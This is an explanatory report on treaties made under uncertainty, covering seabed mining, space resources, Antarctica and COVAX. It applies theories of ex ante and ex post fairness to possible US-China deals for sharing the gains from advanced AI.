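In the 1960s, many engineers expected companies to start dredging the Pacific floor for nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed in 1967 that the seabed beyond national borders should be the common heritage of mankind. States negotiated the terms from 1973 to 1982 and put them in Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which puts a new International Seabed Authority in charge of mining that seabed.

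By 1982 it was clear who could mine the seabed, but not when or whether mining would be profitable. Companies from North America, Western Europe and Japan had formed consortia, one of which had raised about 800 tonnes of nodules in 1978. A resolution that accompanied the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea listed the candidates for privileged early claims: France, India, Japan, the Soviet Union and four consortia with members from eight industrial countries.

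One rule in Part XI works like letting one child cut a cake and another choose the first slice. An applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over its survey data. The Authority then reserved one part for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company, and the applicant could mine only the other. The applicant had reason to divide the area fairly, even if nobody else was able to mine, because it could expect to lose the better part. Without the data requirement, it could have hidden a rich deposit in the part that looked worse.

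Other terms required more of the industrial states, including money and technology for the Enterprise. When the conference voted in April 1982, 130 states voted in favour, 17 abstained and four, including the United States, voted against. President Reagan announced in July that the United States would not sign. He objected to limits on production, compulsory transfers of technology and amendments that could bind the country without its consent. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

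An American negotiator in 1982 could imagine hardly any future in which the United States would depend on the Enterprise for its share of seabed mining, so Part XI offered the country almost no insurance. By Forethought's formula, a party with a 99.9 percent chance of winning will accept no less than 99 percent of the prize, but Part XI required miners to give up one site out of every two.

The United States also had an alternative in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress had passed in 1980. Alberts and Alegría explain in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the act was meant as an interim measure until states agreed on a treaty. It imposed a tax of 0.75 percent of the minerals' market value, which would go into a fund for sharing revenue under a future treaty. The tax expired in 1990, before anyone had mined anything.

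By late 1993, enough states had ratified the Convention to bring it into force, but almost all were developing countries. The Authority would have had few members able to mine or to fund its work. Governments therefore rewrote Part XI in a July 1994 agreement.

| Term in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|
| Miners had to sell the Enterprise technology that it could not buy on the open market | Removed |
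| The Authority limited production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land | Removed |
| Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine | Removed; the Enterprise would start through joint ventures |
| Miners owed a fixed fee of $1 million a year, even before production | Removed; a fee would start with commercial production |
| A later conference could change the system for all members by a three-quarters majority | Removed |
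| Applicants offered two sites and the Authority reserved one | Kept, but whoever had offered the reserved site got first refusal on a joint venture there |

The industrial states won these concessions without opening a mine. Like a leader in AI that threatens to race, they could get better terms because they had an alternative to joining. The concessions persuaded nearly all of them to join the Convention, which now has 172 parties. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate never approved it.

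The Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, but nobody has yet applied to it for permission to mine. Nauru and Tonga each sponsored a company to explore a reserved site, and both companies are now subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The two countries may earn fees and royalties, although a company from a rich country would do the mining, much as critics of the original system had wanted.

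In April 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up licences for mining in international waters under the 1980 act. Alberts and Alegría found about a dozen applications since then, from at least seven companies. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich stretch of the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii, the areas that companies hold or have requested under American law are about half as large as those the Authority has designated for mining. Some overlap with sites that the Authority has reserved for developing countries, so even the rule that survived in 1994 is now at risk.

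The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the American licences, treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas that any state may exercise with reasonable regard for others. The Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute this. American law does not require miners to pay the Authority anything.

The mining application that has advanced furthest is from The Metals Company's American subsidiary. In January 2026, NOAA published a rule that lets a company apply to explore and to mine at the same time, and the subsidiary applied the next day. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the company enlarged the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. The new area includes parts of the seabed that its Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries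 hold under contracts with the Authority. NOAA announced in an official notice that the application contained all the required information. WorkBoat reports that NOAA made this finding on 28 April and that it is not an approval.

As of November 2026, NOAA had not granted the permit. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the agency expects to decide on the application by mid-December. But The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) says this decision covers only certification, a finding that the company has the money and skill to mine and that its plan meets the law's requirements. NOAA had postponed the decision, previously expected at the end of October, so that it could read more than 1,600 public comments. The company expects the permit itself before the last quarter of 2027.

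NOAA has already certified a separate, exploration-only application from the same subsidiary, according to the agency's July letter to the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2026). Conservation groups sued over that decision in September. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), they accuse the agency of withholding its studies of the project's effects from the public.

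Nobody has started commercial mining in the international seabed, so there are no proceeds yet, even though the dispute over how to share them has lasted for more than 40 years.

### The Moon and space resources

The Outer Space Treaty is the closest precedent for an agreement made during an AI race, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed it while each was trying to reach the Moon first. They signed on 27 January 1967, two and a half years before the first landing, when neither could be sure of winning. Article II bars states from acquiring the Moon by claiming, using or occupying it. Article I requires the exploration and use of space to benefit all countries, but doesn't specify how much each should receive.

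The United States won the race in July 1969 and planted its flag. Later that year, Congress declared that the flag was a gesture of national pride and not a claim to territory. The United States kept its promise but gave up very little by doing so. Nobody could profit from bringing anything home from the Moon, and the United States had raced mainly for prestige, which it did not have to share. It kept nearly all of the 382 kilograms of rock its astronauts collected and gave small fragments to other countries.

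In the Moon Agreement of 1979, governments tried to settle who owned the Moon's resources. The agreement made them the common heritage of mankind and promised to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploration. But it left the actual division to later talks, to be held when exploitation "is about to become feasible", by which time everyone would have a good idea of who was ahead. This delay gave up the main advantage of negotiating early, and the words "common heritage" still put off the states most likely to mine.

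The Moon Agreement has only 17 parties, compared with well over 100 for the 1967 treaty. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. Saudi Arabia did, but it signed the American-led Artemis Accords in 2022 and withdrew from the Moon Agreement effective January 2024.

States that hoped to profit from space mining wrote their own rules instead. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell the resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws between 2017 and 2021. Eight countries signed the Artemis Accords in 2020, and more than 50 have now joined. The signatories hold that extracting resources is not in itself a territorial claim. The Accords are not legally binding and do not require countries to share revenue. The 1967 ban on territorial claims remains in force, but these countries interpret it as allowing companies to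 own what they extract.

### Antarctica

By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952, Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

Twelve states, including all of these, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Under Article IV, no country gave up its claim, none could make a new one, and nothing done while the treaty was in force could strengthen or weaken a claim. A government could therefore no longer win territory by building more stations than its rivals, which removed a reason to race. The treaty also allowed each country with voting rights to inspect the others' stations at any time.

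The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty knew which countries claimed which territory but not whether the ice covered anything valuable, and they left minerals out of the treaty. The provision for a review after 30 years gave them a way to leave if the continent turned out to have valuable resources. Forethought thinks this provision may have made the treaty possible. From June 1991, any voting member could call a conference to amend the treaty. If an amendment approved there did not come into force within two years, any member could give notice to withdraw. No member has called such a conference.

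The high oil prices of the 1970s made Antarctic minerals more attractive. In 1988, the treaty's members completed a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls, but Australia and France decided not to ratify it. In October 1991, the members signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research and sets no end date for the ban. From 2048, any voting member can request a conference to review it, but lifting the ban would require both binding rules for mining and ratification by three quarters of the voting members, including every state that had a vote in 1991.

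The ban has held, but no country has yet had a profitable mine to give up. Extraction beneath or beside the ice would have been extremely expensive, so countries lost little by promising not to mine.

A similar ban would be much less attractive for AI. In the running example, a ban that kept the United States and China at their present 10 units would be worth less to each than an even chance of winning 10,000, which is worth 100 guaranteed units. With logarithmic utility, both would prefer the ban only if the prize were smaller than 100 units, or if racing carried more than a 50 percent risk of a catastrophe that left each side with 1 unit. (These thresholds use Forethought's payoffs but are not in its paper.)

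### Vaccines

COVAX was a purchasing pool that governments joined in 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine had succeeded. The World Health Organization ran it with Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. The pool would reserve doses of many candidate vaccines, then divide the ones that worked among countries in proportion to population, until each country had enough for 20 percent of its people. Richer countries paid for their own doses. They could either commit to buying with a deposit of $1.60 a dose, or pay $3.10 a dose upfront and keep the right to refuse particular vaccines.

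Gavi presented the pool to richer governments as insurance. It estimated that about one in five vaccine candidates in human trials would succeed, so a country that ordered only one would have about a 20 percent chance of getting a vaccine. CEPI was supporting nine candidates in August 2020. If their successes were independent, a country in a pool of all nine would have about an 87 percent chance.

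By 21 September 2020, 64 richer economies had joined COVAX, alongside 92 poorer ones that were eligible for subsidised doses. China joined in October, while Russia stayed out. The Trump administration refused, and the United States joined only after President Biden took office in January 2021.

Many of the richer members also bought directly from manufacturers, or relied on the European Commission to do so. Anthony So and Joshua Woo reported in the *BMJ* that governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses in this way by mid-November 2020. Just over half were for high-income countries, which had 14 percent of the world's people.

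The same calculation shows why rich countries needed the pool less. By August 2020 the United States had contracts for six candidates, which on the same assumptions gave it a 74 percent chance of at least one success. Three of the six were also among CEPI's nine, so joining the pool would have given it access to 12 candidates and raised that chance to about 93 percent, a gain of only 19 percentage points. In return, it would have had to take its doses at the same pace as everyone else. A poor country that could not afford its own orders gained far more from the pool.

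Governments also controlled the factories on their territory. COVAX depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India held back vaccine exports for much of 2021 while its own epidemic was at its worst. Britain gave its first vaccination in December 2020, more than two months before COVAX's first free doses reached Ghana.

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth only in mid-January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered almost 2 billion doses to 146 economies. Its organisers estimate that it prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer countries. The pool was a large achievement as aid, but it failed to give its members equal access when vaccines were scarcest.

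A government with several strong AI laboratories is like a rich country with several vaccine contracts. If it can tax or control all the laboratories, it loses little when one overtakes another. It needs a foreign partner only as insurance in case the winning laboratory is abroad.

### How much the parties knew

Most of the states in these four cases knew from the start that they would never lead. But in two of the cases, states were uncertain about what mattered most. Neither superpower knew which of them would reach the Moon first, and no claimant knew what lay under Antarctica. The strongest states joined both agreements and have kept them. With Part XI and COVAX, they could predict that they would mostly be giving, and they stayed out, rewrote the terms or made separate arrangements.

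This pattern fits the idea that states agree more easily when they cannot foresee their position, but it could be explained just as well by how much they had to give up. The superpowers promised not to claim a place that nobody could use, and the Antarctic Treaty let every claimant keep its legal position. Industrial states would have had to give up money and technology under Part XI, and rich countries had to accept slower access to vaccines under COVAX. Four cases are too few to distinguish between the two explanations, particularly as no winner handed over a large gain in any of them.

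There is even less evidence that uncertainty made the terms fairer. Part XI promised a great deal to poor countries, but they were the majority at the conference that wrote it. Their votes better explain its generosity than any doubt among the industrial states about who would be able to mine.

The provisions that lasted mostly required governments to refrain from something or to let others check on them, such as the bans on territorial claims and the Antarctic inspections. Those that required a likely leader to transfer money or technology either were removed, as in 1994, or never took effect, as on the Moon. An early sharing deal for AI would depend on such transfers. But if the two sides had close to even odds of leading, each would have a real chance of receiving them, which was not the case under Part XI.

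Of the transfers, only the rule reserving one mining site out of two survived the rewriting of Part XI. It also works when the applicant knows it is ahead, because the applicant still has reason to make the two parts equal. A winner in AI that owed its rival half of the Sun's energy or half the claims to other stars could divide the energy or claims into two lots and let the rival choose. Both sides would need the same information about the lots, and each lot would have to be useful on its own. Military superiority cannot be divided in this way. The American applications for reserved sites show that a state may still seek the part set aside for others, so the rival would need some way to defend its lot.

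## Fair when signed and fair afterwards

A party that wants to get out of an agreement will usually call it unfair. Suppose the United States and China sign when each has an even chance of winning the AI race, and the United States wins. If they agreed on equal shares, American officials may ask why they owe 5,000 units to a rival that built nothing comparable. If they agreed that the winner would keep 95 percent, Chinese officials may ask why they should accept 500 units when the United States has 9,500. Does it answer either complaint that both governments had the same prospects when they signed?

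Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that economists can apply the principle of respecting unanimous preferences either before the outcome is known (*ex ante*) or afterwards (*ex post*). At even odds, both powers prefer either contract to racing, so the *ex ante* version supports signing. Once the outcome is known, a winner who agreed to an even split would rather keep everything, so the two powers' preferences are no longer unanimous.

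### Why equal prospects might be enough

John Harsanyi gave the *ex ante* view its best-known foundation in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that individuals rank risky options by expected utility, that society should do the same, and that society should be indifferent between two options if every individual is. As Epstein and Segal (1992) explain in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi also imagined someone choosing between societies, knowing they would have an equal chance of being any member of the one they chose. They would choose the society with the highest average utility.

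In Forethought's example, the two powers' utilities add up to 4 if the winner keeps everything, 6.7 if it keeps 95 percent and 7.4 if they share equally. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is therefore highest under an even split, whoever wins.

A simpler argument rests on consent. A homeowner whose house never burns down can't ask for her premiums back, because the insurance protected her while she needed it. Similarly, a winner that owes 5,000 units would have received the same amount if it had lost, and it signed because it preferred that protection to the gamble.

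If nobody had signed a deal, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981) would ask what insurance people would have bought. He distinguished option luck, which comes from gambles that people choose to take, from brute luck, such as being born blind. His test is to imagine that people have equal resources and face the same risk of disability, ask how much insurance the average person would buy, and use taxes to provide that much. Applied to AI, the test would require the winner to pay what it would have promised when all the rivals had an equal chance of winning, even if it never signed a deal. But Dworkin had earlier argued against Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A winner will feel less bound by a promise it never made, so the rivals have reason to sign a real one.

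Consent also counts for less when the parties disagree about the odds. Mongin and Pivato note that Harsanyi's theorem does not extend well from known probabilities to people's own beliefs. If two governments let the winner keep 95 percent because each is 95 percent sure of winning, as in the earlier example, their agreement rests on a mistake. The loser then has a stronger complaint than if it had only been unlucky.

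### Outcomes and chances

The case for judging outcomes is that people have to live with what they get. A Chinese citizen born after the race would inherit the small share her government received, but would never have had the chance her government had of getting a larger one.

In a comment on Harsanyi's article, Diamond (1967) described a government that has one indivisible good and two citizens, A and B, with equal claims to it. The government can give the good to A or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Either way, one person gets the good and the other gets nothing, so someone who looks only at outcomes has no reason to prefer the coin. Harsanyi's sum is also the same in both cases, because it depends on what people prefer beforehand but not on how equal their chances are. Many people still think the coin is fairer because it gives B a chance.

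Epstein and Segal replace Harsanyi's sum with a formula that can reward equal chances. One formula of their type adds the product of the two people's expected utilities to the sum. If the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it, giving it to A scores

1 + 0 + (1 × 0) = 1,

and tossing a coin scores

½ + ½ + (½ × ½) = 1.25.

(The particular formula is an illustration and does not come from their paper.)

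Rivals can divide most of the gains from AI, so they don't have to leave the split to chance. But a decisive military advantage may be indivisible. If only one government can hold it, the rivals may be able to equalize only their chances of getting it, and the loser will still have to live under the winner's power.

Someone who values equal chances also has to decide what to do once the outcome is known. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells a story by the economist Mark Machina about a mother with one treat and two children. She tosses a coin and Abby wins. Her brother Ben points out that their mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child, so she should toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance. A party that accepted a 95–5 contract, lost the AI race and then asks for a new division is in Ben's position.

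Rawls thought people behind a veil of ignorance should not take such gambles. They would have no basis for estimating their chances, would care little about gains beyond a secure minimum, and might end up in an intolerable position. He also thought they should not agree to terms they might be unable to keep. He concluded that they would choose his difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* notes that Rawls did not consider such extreme caution rational when people know the odds. It adds that the principle could apply to people's expectations or to how they actually fare, and that Rawls favoured expectations.

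AI rivals have some idea of their odds, so they are not in the complete ignorance that Rawls had in mind. But they do risk an intolerable outcome in the running example, where the loser falls to 1 unit and gets no second attempt. Rawls's concern about whether people can keep to the terms also applies, though under an early sharing deal it is the winner who will find that hard.

### How timing changes the answer

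Equal shares of a fixed prize can be fair both when the parties sign and afterwards. In *Fairness under Uncertainty*, Gajdos and Tallon (2002) consider risk-averse parties who share the same beliefs and divide a single good whose total does not depend on luck. For these parties, an even split is the only division that is efficient when they sign and leaves nobody envying anyone afterwards.

The answer can change if sharing is wasteful. Suppose the United States and China have even odds, but half of what the winner hands over is wasted, perhaps because AI systems built for one country work badly in the other. They adopt the rule that both should be equally well off, and as well off as possible. If they apply it after the race, the winner keeps 3,333 units and gives up 6,667, of which 3,333 reach the loser.

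If they apply the same rule before the race, they need only equalise their expected utilities. With logarithmic utility, the best contract lets the winner keep 5,000 units and gives the loser 2,500. It is worth about 3,536 guaranteed units to each side at signing, so both prefer it to waiting. The table compares this rule with Harsanyi's. (The waste is an added assumption, and the results are this report's own calculation.)

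| Rule | Applied before the race | Applied after the race |
|---|---|---|
| Make both sides equally well off | Winner 5,000, loser 2,500 | 3,333 each |
| Maximise the sum of their utilities | Winner 5,000, loser 2,500 | Winner 5,000, loser 2,500 |

Myerson (1981) analysed this timing effect in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. One of his theorems implies that if a rule wastes no possible gains and always gives the same result before and after the parties learn who leads, it must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a weighted sum of utilities. His other theorem requires only that nobody expects to lose if the parties apply the rule early, and that removing options they would have rejected anyway doesn't change the result. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules meet these conditions. Other rules can give one side a reason to wait, as always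 halving the surplus did for the favourite in the earlier example of two governments.

The same ambiguity affects disaster relief, as *Catastrophic risk and egalitarian principles for relief programmes* (2007) explains. A government that wants to help the worst-off will protect the people with the worst prospects before a flood, but afterwards it will help those the flood ruined, who may be different people. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006) argues that scholars have paid far too little attention to this problem.

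In the AI example, a loser with 2,500 units can say that equality now requires 3,333, and the winner can reply that when they signed, both sides preferred the contract that leaves the loser with 2,500. Both claims are true. The two sides could prevent some of this dispute by stating in the contract that they chose its terms to equalise their prospects, but the loser would still have to live on 2,500 units.

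### What people judge to be fair

*Dictating the Risk* (Brock, Lange and Ozbay, 2013) tested whether people care about prospects or outcomes when their own money is at stake. Half of the 152 participants, all students at the University of Maryland, were "dictators" who each divided 100 tokens with a stranger in six tasks. In the standard task, the tokens were worth money. In others, giving tokens raised the stranger's chance of winning a prize. Sometimes only one of the two could win, so giving tokens lowered the dictator's own chance.

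A dictator who cared only about final payoffs would give nothing when just one person could win, because the result would be unequal anyway. But most of those who gave money in the standard task also took the stranger's chances into account. Dictators generally gave less when the stranger would receive only a chance of a payoff, even though the expected payoffs were the same. Brock and colleagues concluded that people probably care about both chances and outcomes.

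Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in a comment on *Dictating the Risk*, argued that concern for chances alone might explain the results. They pointed out that choices did not differ significantly between the most relevant tasks and that the analysis assumed dictators were risk-neutral. Brock and colleagues defended their work in a reply. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people care about chances than that they also care about outcomes.

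In *Just Luck* (2013), Alexander Cappelen and colleagues let people choose between safe and risky options, then allowed redistribution once the results were known. Many participants considered only people's opportunities beforehand, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards. Many also objected more to inequality from luck than to inequality from choices. The winner of an AI race would therefore have reason to present its lead as the reward for greater effort. That could be unfair to a loser that had slowed its research because the deal made it safe to do so.

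Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people change their minds about what is fair as they learn more. Subjects took part in lotteries that would each give a $10 donation to one of two poor Kenyan families. Each lottery had 20 tickets. A computer had already assigned ten of them, often unevenly, and the subject assigned the other ten. For example, if the computer gave one family eight tickets and the other two, the subject could equalise the families' chances by giving the first family two and the second eight. Subjects then learned whether the winning ticket was among their ten, but not which ticket it was. If it was among them, they could reassign their tickets.

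The 71 subjects in the main group revised 68 percent of these choices. Across four groups, the most common pattern (44 percent of cases) was to equalise the families' overall chances at first and then split the ten remaining tickets equally. Subjects equalised the overall chances and kept that division in only 17 percent of cases.

Such revisions undo the original aim. Suppose family A holds all ten of the computer's tickets and family B all ten of the subject's, so each has a 50 percent chance. If the subject will split her tickets equally between the families whenever one of them wins, family A's chance rises to 75 percent, because it wins outright half the time and has an even chance the other half. None of the subjects commented on this conflict, and some explained that they had followed the same principle both times.

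Another 72 subjects could give up the right to revise before they heard the news. They chose to do so in 41 percent of cases, insisted on keeping it in 30 percent and had no preference in the rest. Those most likely to revise were less keen than others to give up the right, though they should have been the keenest if they had wanted to protect their original plan. Andreoni and colleagues infer that people most commonly apply a simple rule afresh each time, which is to treat both families equally from then on.

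If the public judges an AI deal this way, it may turn against a contract that leaves the loser with very little, even if everybody thought it fair at signing. An even split is safer because it also looks fair afterwards. But the subjects in this experiment were dividing money between strangers, while a winner's citizens would have their own money at stake. Knowing which side you are on can bias your judgement of what is fair, as the negotiations over the motorcycle lawsuit suggested.

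### People outside the deal

Only a few countries are uncertain whether they will lead in AI. Most governments already know that they will not, so they have no chance of winning that they could trade for a share of the gains. Someone behind a true veil of ignorance, who didn't know their own nationality, would have about a four in five chance of living in neither the United States nor China.

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) warns that sharing schemes may strengthen the two leading powers instead of giving others more control. Poorer countries have to choose allies and suppliers from the two sides, and what they receive may leave them dependent. The article suggests that countries with bargaining power, such as India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could make their own demands. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining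 money with technology transfer and training, while preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

Forethought defends early deals on the grounds that they improve the prospects of everyone involved and hurt nobody else. It is hard to say whether a deal between two powers would hurt others. Forethought argues that a world with two powerful systems would allow more comparison, competition and moral diversity than a world with one. But two powers that no longer feared each other would have less reason to compete for allies, and could agree to divide resources that other countries might have claimed.

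The surplus is large enough to pay outsiders too. If the two powers gave 2,000 units to the rest of the world and kept 4,000 each, both would still prefer the deal to racing as long as neither had more than about a 90 percent chance of winning. Forethought mentions that the two powers could spend some of the surplus on moral public goods, which benefit everyone who shares a moral aim. But the powers have no self-interested reason to do so, and outsiders can't make them.

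The veil is also only partial between the two powers. At odds of 90 to 10, the favourite can use its existing advantage to demand at least 40 percent of the prize, and the weaker side's consent does not make that advantage fair. Gajdos and Tallon describe a stricter standard, under which everyone starts with an equal claim on the uncertain total and can then trade. People may end up with different amounts, but nobody can complain of a worse start, since everyone could have kept an equal share.

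### Agreeing before anyone understands the stakes

Russia tried something close to equal, freely tradable claims in the 1990s, when its government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the nation's wealth. Forethought recounts that most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with stock markets, soon sold their vouchers for trivial sums. Much of the wealth ended up with a small group of insiders. The government also contributed to this by letting a few bankers acquire valuable oil and metals companies cheaply in the loans-for-shares auctions of 1995. Still, the example shows that equal claims can do little to protect people who urgently need money and don't know what their claims are worth.

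According to Forethought, the main objection to early deals is that people may not understand what they are giving up. They might trade away resources because they see no use for so much wealth, then discover uses they would have cared about. They might also act on moral views that they later reject. If AI replaces most human work, they may be unable to earn back what they gave up. Forethought distinguishes a party that misunderstood what it was signing, which might have grounds for complaint, from a winner that reasoned well and merely wishes it had not insured itself.

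How much a government loses from one possible mistake depends on when it signs. Suppose it accepts an even split because it thinks it is very averse to risk, but later decides that it should have valued every unit equally. If it signed at even odds, it gave up an average of about 5,000 units for a guaranteed 5,000, so it lost almost nothing. If it signed when it had a 90 percent chance of winning, it gave up an average of 9,000 for the same guaranteed 5,000. These figures use Forethought's payoffs but are not in its paper. Refusing to sign can also be a mistake, and the parties can't correct it once they know who has won.

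Forethought suggests several guardrails, mostly for individuals. One is a test people would have to pass before trading claims on future resources. A test might have protected some Russians who did not understand their vouchers, but it would not have helped those who understood them and still needed cash. The test could also reserve the most valuable trades for the wealthy and well advised. Nobody could set such a test for the governments of the United States and China, though both could require a public debate and a legislative vote before a treaty took effect.

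Judges could also void a deal if one party had seriously misjudged it. Courts already release people from some contracts because of duress, mistake or extremely one-sided terms. Forethought would allow broader grounds, and suggests that the parties could let a future AI model decide whether they had reasoned badly. But a winner might claim that it had judged badly when it had only been unlucky. If it had a one in four chance of escaping an even split this way, the deal would be worth about 1,880 guaranteed units to each side at signing instead of 5,000. An AI model built by the winner might also be biased towards the winner.

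A rule for voiding agreements should therefore depend only on what the parties could have known when they signed. The economist Justin Leroux similarly argues that, because chance accounts for part of any outcome, a fair division of costs and gains after the fact must use the information people had when they made their decisions. A court could follow this principle by examining the forecasts and advice each government had at signing. Two states would have to appoint the judge in advance and find some way to make the winner accept the ruling.

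A cap on what anyone can promise is easier to apply, because nobody has to judge another party's wisdom. Forethought suggests, for example, letting individuals commit at most 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. If the two powers adopted the same limit, the winner would keep 9,000 units and pay the loser 1,000. If each side were equally likely to win, the deal would be worth as much to each as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 5,000 for an even split and 100 for no deal.

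The cap also leaves most of the gains uncommitted until people understand them better, and it does so for longer than an expiry date would. It suits individuals particularly well, since they could lose no more than a tenth of their claim in a bad trade. Between states, it protects the winner from a serious mistake, but it leaves the loser with a ninth of the winner's resources and possibly too weak to defend its share.
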